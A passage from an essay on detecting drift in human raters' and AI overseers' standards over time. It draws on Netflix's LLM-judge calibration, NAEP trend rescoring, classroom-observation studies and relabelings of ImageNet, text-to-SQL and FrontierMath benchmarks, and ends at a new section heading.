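Agreement fell in the Setswana project, which at least warned the organizers that something was wrong. If all the annotators shift in the same direction, there may be no such warning. The weekly check that Netflix staff describe in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* has this weakness. Human raters judge about 300 short explanations of why the service recommends a title. The team treats the majority label as the truth, scores the AI judge and each rater against it, and requires

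$$M(\text{AI judge})\ \ge\ \operatorname{mean}\big(M(\text{raters})\big)-2\,\operatorname{sd}\big(M(\text{raters})\big)$$

where *M* is a measure such as the share of bad explanations that a judge rejects, and sd is the standard deviation across raters. A score below this limit raises an alert.

Suppose that in January the majority fails 60 of 300 explanations. The AI judge rejects 54 of those 60 (90%) and passes 228 of the other 240 (95%). By July, all the raters have come to trust confident wording, and in a similar sample they pass 20 explanations that they would have failed in January. The AI judge hasn't changed. It rejects 36 of the 40 remaining failures (still 90%) and passes 230 of the 260 explanations that the raters now pass (88%). If individual raters match the majority on 94% of passes on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the limit is 86%. The AI judge's 88% therefore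 doesn't trigger an alert, even though the raters now pass a third of the explanations they would have failed in January.

A larger shift might trigger an alert, but the team would then retune the AI judge on the latest human labels, matching it to the raters' new standard. If only some of the raters shifted, disagreement among raters would increase the standard deviation and loosen the limit. The designers reasonably chose a flexible limit to avoid penalizing the AI judge in weeks when the explanations are difficult. Their check can detect that the judge and the raters have diverged, but it can't identify which of them changed.

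The team could find out by auditing the raters with some of the about 900 labeled explanations it collected before the online test. But it deliberately kept passes and failures nearly balanced in that collection, although failures are much rarer in ordinary output. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore show the false shift described in the previous section, and the analysis would have to correct for it.

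### What discussion can fix

Some disagreement comes only from unclear instructions. Suppose the guidelines tell overseers to reject "unsafe medical advice" without mentioning advice that is safe for most adults but dangerous in pregnancy. One overseer accepts all such answers and another rejects them. More practice won't help, and a model trained on their verdicts will get contradictory signals. A ten-minute discussion and one new sentence in the guidelines could solve the problem.

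Labeling teams often report large gains from this kind of work. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with unstated parts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.018 in the first training set to 0.454 in the third as the team refined its guidelines. The rise was steepest after the team narrowed the task to controversial content, so the change of task may explain part of it. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), which divides citizens' contributions to public consultations into separate arguments, four of the five annotators met after a third of the work to discuss contributions that two people had annotated very differently. A measure of how much the annotators' divisions differed fell from 0.10 to 0.08, a small gain that a month of practice without a meeting might also have produced.

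Agreement can also rise because people adopt the same mistake, so evidence on accuracy is more useful. *Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which two people independently marked each internet meme for 22 persuasion techniques, then met with a third person to agree on a final answer. Each week an expert in argumentation re-annotated 100 of the finished memes and later discussed the errors with the team. Over the project, the individual annotators' kappa with the expert ranged from 0.13 to 0.38, while kappa for the answers agreed after discussion ranged from 0.46 to 0.61.

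This is the best evidence here that discussion improves verdicts, but some of the gain probably has other sources. Two people will notice more techniques in a meme than one, even if their lists are merged without discussion. Comparing the discussed answers with merged lists would show what the conversation added. The expert also met the team every week, so the annotators may have been learning the expert's interpretations, including any mistaken ones. And if the expert could see the agreed answers while checking them, the expert's own answers would tend to match them more closely.

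Bassi and colleagues also tested whether agreement between annotators predicts correctness, measured against the expert's labels, and found only weak, non-significant correlations. With just 13 weekly sessions, a correlation had to exceed about 0.55 to be significant. Still, an organization can't assume that high agreement in a given week means the labels were good.

Feedback worked better for some errors than for others. Labels that the expert rejected came in bursts and fell quickly after the weekly meeting, though the meeting may not explain the whole drop, since unusually bad weeks tend to be followed by better ones anyway. Annotators more often missed a technique altogether (1,102 cases against 706), and these errors persisted despite the feedback. A meeting can correct a misunderstood definition more easily than a failure to notice something. If overseers stop noticing a kind of flaw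 because an AI assistant never mentions it, reminding them of the rules may not be enough.

### A newcomer who saw more stigma

A newcomer's verdicts may show how much an established team's standard depends on its shared history. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), three people at a time judged whether news passages and Reddit posts expressed stigma about mental illness. In the third round, a doctoral student replaced a psychology professor. The newcomer marked 66.7% of 150 texts as stigmatizing, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%.

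| Agreement on whether a text expresses stigma | Round 2 (120 texts) | Round 3 (150 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| The two returning annotators | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| All three annotators | 61.7% | 39.3% |

The newcomer agreed with each returning annotator on only 54% to 55% of the texts. The published percentages imply that in about 90% or more of the disagreements, the newcomer saw stigma and the returning annotator did not. This suggests that the newcomer had a much lower threshold for stigma and was not just careless, since carelessness would have produced disagreements in both directions.

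The newcomer may not have known the conventions that the two returning annotators had worked out in earlier rounds. It's also possible that the returning annotators had drifted together toward a narrow idea of stigma, and that the newcomer was closer to how they would have judged at the start. Their agreement with each other can't show which explanation is right, since they would agree in either case. The study also had only one newcomer, whose personal views may have been unusual. In the same round, the team introduced a new rule for separating texts that display stigma from texts that only discuss it, and the newcomer may have understood the rule differently. Agreement between the returning annotators barely changed under the rule.

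The team settled its disagreements through discussion and revised the guidelines, which is normal when building a dataset because each text needs one label. In an audit, however, the newcomer's original verdicts would be valuable because they came from someone without the team's shared history. An employer can collect similar evidence by having several newcomers judge a sample of cases before their first calibration meeting. If the newcomers all differ from the veterans in the same direction, the auditor should look at the veterans' earlier verdicts on similar cases.

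### How a meeting spreads one person's reading

Discussion increases agreement among labelers whether or not the best argument wins. They may defer to a professor, a manager, or the colleague who speaks first and most confidently, and then apply that person's reading to later cases. If the team also updates its gold questions to match that reading, everyone continues to score well on them.

Calibration meetings could spread the influence of an AI system to people who have never used it. Suppose one of six overseers has worked with an assistant for months and now describes its cautious, heavily qualified answers as "responsible." The others pick up the word in a meeting, and all six begin to favor that style. The auditor would then find no difference between overseers who use the assistant and those who don't. A comparison group therefore needs calibration meetings that no one from the exposed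 group attends.

The choice of cases for discussion can also hide a shared shift. Teams usually discuss the items on which people disagreed, as the annotators for *The GDN-CC Dataset* did, so an item on which everyone has changed in the same direction never comes up. To correct for this, the organizer can add a few old cases from outside the audit set that everyone now agrees on but that the team judged differently a year earlier.

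Holding meetings mainly before the work that matters can limit their influence. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find ambiguities and revise the guidelines. Five annotators then labeled each remaining item independently. An auditor could likewise settle the obvious ambiguities before the first snapshot. But new kinds of cases will appear during a year of work, and if an employer banned all later meetings, each overseer would have to invent its own rule for them.

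### Recording private verdicts

Meetings do less damage to an audit if there is a record of what each overseer thought beforehand. Before the meeting, each overseer independently judges the cases on the agenda and writes a short reason. The software locks these verdicts, and nobody sees them until all are in. After the discussion, each overseer judges the cases again in private and is free to disagree with the group. The custodian stores both verdicts along with the group's decision, the date, who attended and any change to the guidelines.

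The private verdicts from before and after the discussion show which overseers changed their minds and in which direction. Suppose six overseers discuss ten cases. In five of them, only one or two overseers wanted to accept the answer beforehand, always including the same person, but all six accept it afterward. That person may have pointed out a fact the others had missed, or may simply be persuasive. If some cases have independently checkable answers, the custodian can count how often the group moved toward the correct one. The custodian can also compare the group's decisions with a majority vote of the earlier private verdicts to see whether the discussion did better.

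An overseer who changes an answer on a discussed case may not apply the new reading to other cases. To check, the custodian can again give overseers matched new cases, half before the meeting and half after. A jump in the acceptance rate would suggest that the meeting changed how they judge, especially if a team that didn't meet showed no jump.

Cases in the audit set should never appear on a meeting agenda, because overseers would remember the group's answer. The example schedule from earlier also needs a fixed policy on meetings. If the team held none before the AI assistant arrived and one every week afterward, the auditor couldn't separate the assistant's effect from that of the meetings. Holding meetings equally often in both periods, with similar agendas, would make the comparison fairer. An overseer could still pass on the assistant's influence in a meeting, so the auditor should also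 compare the private verdicts each person gave before the first meeting held after the assistant arrived.

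## Rescoring old examination answers to check for drift

Examination bodies were comparing old and new verdicts long before AI overseers became a concern. If students score higher on a question than students did eight years earlier, either the students have improved or the raters have become more generous. To find out which, an examination body can use trend rescoring, in which current raters score some of the old answers and their scores are compared with the originals.

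The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of American schoolchildren, has rescored old answers for decades. *Number of 1996 Constructed-Response Items Rescored in 2000*, a table from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the federal agency that runs NAEP, shows that raters rescored old answers to 126 mathematics questions. Students answer these questions in their own words, so a person has to judge each answer. In 2022, NCES had 231 raters for about 1.5 million such answers in reading alone.

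### From the archive to the current raters

*NAEP Item Scoring Process*, which NCES published in 2005, and the agency's later technical documentation describe these steps:

1. Before a question first counts, specialists finish its scoring guide and choose real student answers to illustrate each score. They archive all of this and rarely change the guide afterward.
2. Raters score the students' answers. A second rater scores a random sample of them, about 1,000 in a large assessment, which shows how often two raters agreed that year.
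3. When a later assessment uses the question again, trainers teach it to the current raters from the archived materials. On complex questions, raters also have to match experts' scores on a qualifying set. In 2005 the pass mark was 70%.
4. The scoring software shows the current raters a pool of answers from the earlier assessment. They must meet the program's standard on these before they score any new answers, and they must keep meeting it throughout the scoring period.
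5. Staff compare the new scores with the old ones, looking at both the rate of exact agreement and the average score.
6. If the scores don't match well enough, staff look for the cause. They also write down how they handled any new type of answer, so that the next team can do the same.

Raters presumably know they are being tested on the old answers they must score correctly before starting, so the old answers they score later in the period are a better guide to their ordinary work.

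Two raters often disagree even in the same year, so the agreement check compares agreement across years with agreement in the earlier year. NCES expects the two to be within 8 percentage points of each other for questions with two or three score levels, and within 10 points for those with four to six. Cohen's kappa should also be above 0.7 for questions with two or three levels and above 0.6 for the others. A lower value prompts an investigation.

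On its own, this check could miss a large shift. Suppose two raters in the earlier year agreed on 95% of answers to a right-or-wrong question. The current raters are just as careful, but they accept additional answers, 8% of the total, that the earlier raters would have rejected. Agreement falls to 87%, still within the tolerance, but the share of answers marked right rises by 8 points. Among 1,000 rescored answers, about 105 would change from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. McNemar's test gives *z* = 80/√130 ≈ 7, so a comparison of average scores would easily detect the shift. But both checks can mislead if the rescored answers have a different mix of scores from the original ones, as Donoghue and colleagues showed.

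### Reading answers from 2012, scored again in 2020

For example, in 2020 raters rescored 1,000 answers from 2012 to each of three questions on NAEP's long-term reading test for nine-year-olds. The figures for agreement within 2012 come from NCES's *Item-by-item interrater agreement, reading long-term trend assessment, by age*, and the others come from its *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. The two tables use different codes for the questions, so the pairing here is inferred from each question's place in the test and its number of score levels.

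| Question | Score levels | Two raters in 2012 | 2012 score and 2020 score | Kappa across years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 83% | 77% | 0.66 |
| B | 4 | 95% | 93% | 0.86 |
| C | 4 | 87% | 83% | 0.69 |

All three questions pass NAEP's tests. The 2020 raters gave a different score to 23% of the answers to question A, but two raters in 2012 had already disagreed on 17%.

The remaining 6-point drop in agreement probably reflects a small change over the eight years, not just chance. About 620 answers had two scores in 2012, so the difference between 83% and 77% has a standard error of about 2 points if the answers are independent. They aren't fully independent, because each rater scored many of them, but agreement also fell on the other two questions.

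That change may have come from more noise rather than a different standard. According to *Number of Items, Reading Long-Term Trend Assessment, by Interrater Agreement Range*, two raters agreed on less than 80% of answers for three of the nine reading questions in 2020, compared with two of eleven for the same ages in 2012. These counts are too small to show which explanation is right. The published tables also omit the average scores, so nobody can tell from them whether the 2020 raters were stricter or more generous. If every disagreement on question A was by one level, the average could have moved by anything from zero to 0.23 points in either direction.

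### What an examination body can do about drift

When agreement across years is too low, the usual response is to retrain the raters. Under NCES's *Scoring Monitoring*, the trainer works with a subject specialist to find out whether the training was poor or particular raters need more guidance. NCES can also take a rater off a question. If the current raters disagree too much with one another, they score the whole set again. These measures work well when raters have misunderstood the guide and there is still time to rescore.

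Another option is to leave the raters alone and adjust the scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020), from the Center for Assessment, an American organization that advises on testing, explains the method. If a representative sample of old answers averaged 2.40 points under the earlier raters and averages 2.55 under the current ones, the examination body subtracts the 0.15-point drift from the current year's scores. Zhang and colleagues applied the same principle to correct ratings of AI research ideas.

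This adjustment is less useful for overseers, because it corrects the average but not individual verdicts. Suppose the current raters are more generous only to long answers. Subtracting 0.15 from every score corrects the average but leaves long answers scored too high and short ones too low. An examination body that reports national averages may find that acceptable. A reward model, however, learns from which of two answers a rater prefers. Equal generosity toward all answers wouldn't affect those preferences, and subtracting a constant wouldn't correct a preference for length.

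The analysts can also treat the old question as a new one. NAEP's statistical model normally assumes that students of equal ability have the same chance of each score on a question in both years. If the data don't fit, the analysts can give the question a separate curve for each year. NCES's *Items Showing Poor Item Fit* lists this option along with merging score levels and deleting the question. A question with separate curves still counts toward each year's results but no longer helps to compare the years. NCES gave question B a separate curve in 2012. It published no reason in the table, and the poor fit could come from a change in what schools taught or from drift in the raters.

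NAEP can do this because it has plenty of other questions to link one year's results to another's, including multiple-choice ones that a machine scores. If an employer declared that an overseer's verdicts from before and after March weren't comparable, it would often have nothing else to link the two periods.

NCES rarely deletes a question, but it does so when, for example, students who do well on the rest of the test are less likely to get that question right. An auditor shouldn't copy this by dropping cases on which verdicts have flipped, since those cases are the evidence of drift.

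### Why the older standard wins

NAEP measures how students' performance changes, so it needs raters in different years to apply the same standard, even if that standard isn't the best one available. For question A, NCES merged the two lowest of the five score levels in 2012 "to match 2008 scaling". *Treatment of Items in the Scaling of the 2020 Reading Long-Term Trend* lists the same merger, this time to match 2012. The Center for Assessment states that an adjustment for drift usually doesn't distinguish between moving scores toward better scoring and moving them toward worse.

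Suppose some nine-year-olds interpreted a story in a sensible way that the scoring guide didn't cover. Raters in 2012 gave their answers no credit, but raters in 2020 recognize that they're right. If the 2020 raters follow their own judgment, reading scores rise even though children read no better than before. NAEP therefore has a good reason to make them score as the 2012 raters did. An employer training an AI system has no such reason to hold overseers to their January verdicts.

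Improving a scoring guide creates a similar conflict. The Center for Assessment describes a rubric that asked for "a thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two supporting details. The revised version asked for "the required concept" and two details. Changes of this kind improved agreement between raters by up to 30%, but scores under the new wording aren't directly comparable with the old ones. When NAEP changed its scoring procedures for the arts in 2008, NCES published no agreement figures across years for that assessment.

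An organization can improve its scoring guide and still compare new scores with old ones if raters score a sample of answers under both versions. The difference between the two sets of scores shows how much of a later change comes from the new guide. Similarly, overseers can judge some cases under both the January and July instructions, in random order and with time between the two judgments.

### Raters who drifted for two years

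Rescoring old answers works because the answers don't change. Drift is harder to detect in classroom observation, because teachers may be improving while their raters are drifting. In *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014) separated changes in teaching from rater drift, using ratings of 458 middle school teachers over two years. The ratings followed a standard protocol for judging the quality of teaching and classroom interactions.

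Raters worked from video, so a lesson's date and its scoring date could be far apart. If raters score two groups of similar lessons from the same month half a year apart, and the later scores are lower, the difference must come from the scoring. In simplified form, the model for the score that rater *r* gives to a lesson from date *d* on scoring date *t* is

$$\text{score}=\mu+T(d)+S(t)+R_r(t)+\text{other variation}$$

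Here μ is the overall average, *T* is the trend in teaching quality, *S* is the trend in raters' average generosity, and *R*ᵣ is how far rater *r*'s generosity departs from the raters' average at the time. The other variation includes lasting differences between teachers and a rater's errors on particular lessons.

Teaching quality changed little. The raters drifted a great deal in their first days of scoring and kept drifting more slowly for almost two years. They didn't converge on a common level of severity, and Casabianca and colleagues estimated that the differences between them grew. Even so, these trends explained only a modest part of the variation in scores, compared with the lasting differences between raters and their errors on individual lessons.

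Because raters can drift a lot early on, an overseer's first snapshot shouldn't come from the first days on the job. Later verdicts would differ from it even without any influence from an AI system. The growing differences between raters are another reason to estimate each overseer's shift separately.

The model attributes the drift to the raters but doesn't show whether their judgments got better or worse. A rater who becomes stricter in the first week may be learning to notice weak teaching or growing impatient with it.

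### A testing program where drift hardly mattered

*A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), a summary by the test-scoring company Measurement Incorporated, is much more reassuring. It describes research that three of the company's own staff, Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, published in the *Journal of Educational Measurement* as *Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019). They analyzed three consecutive rounds of a testing program in several American states, from 2016 to 2018.

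The raters' ordinary work included gold questions, which experts had scored. The researchers used these to measure how lenient or severe the raters were each year, then calculated how any change affected students' final scores. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, and raters became slightly more severe on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect was less than one point, on tests whose scores covered a range of 432 to 582 points.

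The two studies are consistent because one measured changes in raters' scoring and the other measured changes in students' results. A final score combines many questions, so drift on one of them has little effect. If raters became more generous by 0.1 points on one essay trait in a 60-point test, a student's total would rise by less than 0.2% of the maximum, which is under one point on a 500-point scale. Scores on the essay traits also moved in opposite directions, so some of the drift cancelled out.

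Overseers' verdicts may not have the same protection. A model trained on separate judgments of accuracy and tone can learn a shift in each, even if the two shifts would cancel in a total. The moderate rise in leniency on some essay traits is therefore more relevant to overseers than the small effect on final scores. The researchers were assessing scoring, which is their employer's business, though the work appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

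### A scoring system and a single overseer

NAEP raters apply a written guide to one question at a time and choose among a handful of scores. An overseer may judge a medical answer, a computer program and a safety argument one after another, with only general instructions for all three. The examination results therefore probably overstate how steady overseers would be, especially where the instructions leave most of the decision to the overseer.

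The raters also change. Someone who scored reading answers in 2012 may well have left by 2020, so trend rescoring mainly tests whether the guides, examples and training still produce the same scores. They could do so even if every rater drifts, as long as the shifts cancel out. Lamprianou, Tsagari and Kyriakou (2020), in *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*, studied raters of the writing paper in a national English examination from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' characteristics were unstable, which made them difficult to predict from one year to the next. Earlier data also became less useful as raters joined and left the group.

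An employer who wants to know whether a particular overseer has changed must therefore give that same person the old cases. Trend rescoring instead tests whether this year's team would accept what last year's team accepted, which the employer may also want to know. A practical advantage is that new team members can't remember the old cases.

With an archive like NAEP's, an employer can also use new people to check for drift on cases that didn't exist in January. In January, the employer stores the instructions and some example cases with their verdicts and reasons. In July, it recruits several people who have never worked with the AI assistant and trains them on this material. It then tests whether they can reproduce January verdicts on cases they haven't seen. If they can, they judge the same July cases as the current overseers. If the new group accepts 45% of these cases and the overseers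 accept 60%, the overseers have probably moved away from the January standard.

The new group will copy the January overseers' judgment imperfectly. Different people disagree with each other more than one person disagrees with their own earlier answers, as the study by Abercrombie and colleagues found with crowdworkers, and the January overseers may have relied on knowledge that they never wrote down. The employer can estimate this copying error from the January test cases. If the new group also accepted 10 percentage points fewer of those cases than the January overseers had, about 10 of the 15 points in July probably come from copying error and only 5 from drift.

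## What re-labeling published datasets found

Researchers test AI systems on benchmarks, which are published sets of cases with stored answers. Many of these answers are human verdicts from years ago, and other researchers have since re-labeled the same cases. As an audit, re-labeling is hard to interpret because it usually changes the people, the instructions, the software and the date all at once. A new label that differs from the old one may correct an error, reflect a different procedure or show that people's standards have changed.

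### One label per photograph

The best-known example is ImageNet, whose most widely used test set has 50,000 photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000. To build it, the organizers searched the internet for each term and asked annotators whether that object was in each photograph. Annotators judged each term in isolation, so they could accept a school bus as a "passenger car".

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, let annotators compare alternative labels. Six image-recognition models proposed labels for each photograph, and the original label was always included. If all the models agreed with the original label, the team kept it without checking it. For the other 24,889 photographs, five crowdworkers each saw up to eight proposed labels together and marked every object they were 95% sure was there. Combining their answers gave 57,553 labels for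 46,837 photographs, and the team discarded the 3,163 photographs left without a label.

The original label was among the new ones for 90.02% of photographs. Two models did slightly better, at about 90.5%. Only two pairs of neighbors swapped places in the ranking of the 30 models, but recent progress looked smaller. Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, and only 0.51 among the stronger half.

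More than three quarters of the ImageNet photographs labeled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are also ImageNet labels. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the old label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71.1% of the time. These models had learned which of the correct labels the old procedure tended to record. A model trained on overseers' verdicts could learn the quirks of a review form in the same way.

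### A better label from an unchanged standard

Beyer and colleagues reproduce a photograph whose old label is "monitor" and whose new labels are monitor, desk, computer keyboard, mouse, desktop computer, lamp and studio couch. A single annotator could give the old label in January and the new ones in July while counting an object as present only when 95% sure of it on both dates.

| | January | July |
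|---|---|---|
| Question on the form | Which single object is shown? | Which objects are shown? |
| Objects the annotator is sure of | The seven above | The same seven |
| Stored label | Monitor | All seven |
| A model answers "desk" | Wrong | Right |
| A model answers "banana" | Wrong | Wrong |

The annotator's standard hasn't changed, because the same objects pass the same test of certainty on both dates. The January form accepted only one label, though "monitor" and "desk" were equally correct for the photograph.

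The July label is better, as anyone can check by looking at the photograph. It keeps what was right in January and no longer marks a true answer as false. It also still excludes the banana, so the annotator hasn't become willing to accept anything. But an auditor who saw only the scores would see the model's answer "desk" change from reject to accept, which looks like growing leniency.

The same thing would happen if an employer's form said "Name the main problem with this answer" in January and "Tick every problem" in July. To find out whether an overseer has changed, the auditor has to use the same form both times. Even then, an overseer who names a different main problem may only have chosen arbitrarily again between two equally serious ones.

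### Four error rates for the same photographs

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. For ImageNet, an algorithm used a model's predictions to flag 5,440 doubtful photographs. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each photograph and said whether it showed the object in the original label, the object the model predicted, both or neither. The team counted the label as an error if fewer than three workers chose the original label alone. They found 2,916 errors, or 6% of the ImageNet test set. The average error rate across the ten test sets was at least 3.3%.

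Experts later reviewed a sample that included photographs the algorithm hadn't flagged, and found errors in 16% of those too. This raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet to about 20%. The experts took 13 times as long per photograph as the crowdworkers, and still disagreed with one another at first on 23% of the photographs.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) did the most thorough re-labeling so far for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Their seven trained annotators drew a box around each object they labeled. The team found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the photographs needed more than one label.

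| Count | Original labels in error | Does an old label count as an error if a second listed object is also there? |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, crowdworkers | 6% | Yes |
| Northcutt and colleagues, experts | About 20% | Yes |
| Beyer and colleagues | 10% | No |
| Volkov and colleagues | 12% | No |

Most of the gap between 20% and the other two teams' lower figures comes from the photographs in the last column, where Northcutt's experts saw both objects. Without those photographs, their results imply an error rate of about 9%. The three teams largely agree about what the photographs show but disagree about whether an incomplete label counts as an error. An auditor who reports that some share of an overseer's January verdicts were errors likewise needs to define "error" carefully.

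Volkov and colleagues also had to change the question partway through. They first asked annotators for every visible object, but found that the result depended on how hard each annotator looked. One photograph of a balloon also contained a minivan that people could recognize only by zooming in. The team switched to objects that a viewer notices immediately, and kept revising class definitions as annotators raised new questions. It is now rechecking the finished photographs against the final rules. Comparing an annotator's early and late labels from this project would show many differences caused by the changes in the rules.

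The algorithm flagged only 11% of the photographs, and by the experts' figures, about three quarters of all the errors were in the photographs it didn't flag. Similarly, an auditor who examines only the flipped cases will miss those that the overseer got wrong on both dates.

### When corrections change the ranking

Correcting the errors left the overall ranking of 34 models on ImageNet unchanged. But the ranking changed greatly on the 1,428 photographs for which the crowdworkers had agreed on a replacement label. NASNet, a large model, fell from first on the old labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at learning the systematic mistakes in the labels.

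That may be true, but the way the team chose the photographs probably exaggerates the effect. The algorithm relied on the predictions of another model, ResNet-50, which also determined the replacement labels. The subset therefore favors models that make similar predictions, and ResNet-50 rose to second place. Comparing judges on cases picked because one of them disagreed with the record is similar to sampling cases by earlier verdict.

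The effect of re-labeling on accuracy also depends on how the corrections are scored. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored 103 models on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs, using the labels from Volkov and colleagues. When it accepted either the old label or a new one, which cannot lower a score, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. In a comparison that also removed credit for naming objects that weren't there, 26% of the model's errors became successes and 13% of its successes became errors. Because the model had started with more successes than errors, its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

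### Benchmarks for language models

Recent checks of language-model benchmarks have found even higher error rates. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined two benchmarks in which a system turns a question into a database query. Database experts, helped by an AI agent that flagged suspicious cases, found errors in 52.8% of the 498 examples in one and 62.8% of the 121 they could check in the other. For example, one question asks for enrollment in grades 1 to 12, but the query recorded as correct uses a "K-12" column that includes kindergarten.

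An earlier audit of the first benchmark had reported errors in 32.3% of the examples. The new review found errors in more of them because its reviewers had more help and searched for further cases of each kind of error they identified. When translation raters in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reviewed their own work, they also mainly added errors they had missed. An overseer with more time per case in July than in January could likewise find more errors, and so reject more answers, without having become stricter.

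Jin and colleagues corrected 100 randomly chosen examples and retested 16 systems on them. Some systems moved by as many as nine places in the ranking. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to first. The correlation between the old and corrected rankings was only 0.32, though that figure is imprecise with 16 systems and 100 examples. Around half the original answers were wrong, so it is unsurprising that these rankings were much less robust than ImageNet's.

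FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, is a clearer case of old errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. The corrected version came out on June 12. Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

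Changed standards probably don't explain this, because a mathematical claim doesn't become false when reviewers get stricter. In a discussion of the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the person who wrote one of the published sample problems confirmed that its statement had contained a meaningless formula. Apparently nobody had reported the error until a reader noticed it. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings mostly unchanged, but Epoch AI would be a better source for that claim.

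Other re-labelings changed the procedure. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) refined its guidelines for inferring facts about a speaker from a text, then relabeled texts where there had been disagreement. For the labels "male" and "female", Cohen's kappa between the old and new labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1, barely better than chance, in English and Chinese. The paper attributes this to differences in how annotators infer gender. An English sentence often gives few clues to the speaker's gender, so the label depends heavily on the guidelines for such cases.

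### New labels made with AI help

Re-labelers increasingly see AI suggestions as they work, so the new labels may reflect AI influence. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that model predictions may nudge their annotators. On a set of difficult photographs where GPT-4o disagreed with them, the annotators adopted all or part of its answer about half the time. The new labels raised accuracy by up to 1.2% for conventional image models and by 5–6% for multimodal language models.

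The language models may simply have been right where the old labels were wrong, but part of the gain could come from annotators favoring the answers such models give. This is less likely in the first pass, where the suggestions came from other kinds of models, but the second pass used predictions from multimodal language models.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) isolated the effect of new answer keys by scoring the same stored predictions, about the meanings of 4,861 words in context, against three successive keys. Language models scored higher with each new key. Three older systems gained 3.1 to 3.7 points in total, but a baseline that always picks a word's most common meaning gained 2.7, so a better score against a new key needn't reflect much skill.

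*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) hid the models' answers from the people correcting the answer keys of two logical reasoning benchmarks, which is a sensible precaution. An auditor who asks outsiders to settle flipped cases should likewise hide the AI assistant's advice from them.

### The same question for different people

Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, compared nine datasets for which researchers had repeated the same task after intervals of one week to about 20 years. They measured agreement within each repetition and used two other measures to compare repetitions.

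The first is stability. For tasks with numerical ratings, the analyst averages each repetition's ratings of an item and calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of averages. The second is cross-replication reliability, or xRR, which compares individual raters from different repetitions:

$$\text{xRR}=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between a rater from one repetition and a rater from the other on the same item. *D*ₑ is the average disagreement when the two ratings come from items paired at random. If the second group of raters behaves just like the first, xRR equals the agreement within each group. A much lower value means the groups differ.

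| Task | What changed | Agreement within a repetition | Correlation between repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of concepts to news videos | At least three months passed | 0.25–0.44 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Similarity of two words | About 20 years and the rater pool, between the first repetition and the other two | 0.50–0.59 | 0.84–0.95 |
| Emotions in facial expressions | Raters' region | 0.13–0.50 | Mostly weak |

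The video task shows that averages can be steady even when individual raters disagree a great deal. With 15 raters per item, much of the individual variation cancelled out. This is a reason for an employer to base important decisions on several overseers, but it doesn't show that any one of them is consistent.

In the word task, pairs such as "Arafat" and "peace" got much lower similarity scores in the later repetitions. Events may have weakened the association, as the next section discusses, but the change in raters could also explain the drop. The first group came from a different pool, and each member rated all 353 pairs, while later raters did as many as they liked. The two later repetitions used the same platform and had the highest correlation with each other (0.95), which fits both explanations.

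In the facial expression task, groups of raters differed widely even with no lapse of time. Raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest, along with an international group, watched the same short videos and chose from the same 30 emotions. If an employer had moved this work from one city to another between January and July, someone comparing the labels could have mistaken the change of staff for a large drift in standards.

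Neither measure is good at detecting a shift in one direction. If a second group rates every item exactly one point higher than the first, and no rating hits the top of the scale, the rank correlation between the groups is still 1. If disagreement is measured as the squared difference between ratings, a shift lowers xRR only slightly. For ratings with a standard deviation of 2 points, a half-point shift lowers an xRR of 0.50 to about 0.485. The measures work well for testing whether datasets are reproducible, as Inel and colleagues were doing, but an auditor also needs to compare the average ratings.

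### Returning to a wrong answer

The builders of the second database benchmark had checked it in two rounds, correcting 45% of the examples in the first and only 5% in the second. Jin and colleagues then found errors in most of the examples they could check, which shows that a set of verdicts can stop changing while many of them are still wrong.

An overseer's January snapshot may also be wrong. Suppose an overseer approved the "K-12" query in January, rejected it in April after reading the column's description, and approved it again in July because an AI assistant had called it correct. An audit that compares only January and July finds no flip. Yet both approvals were mistakes, and the April rejection, which looked like drift, was correct.

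## When the correct verdict itself changes

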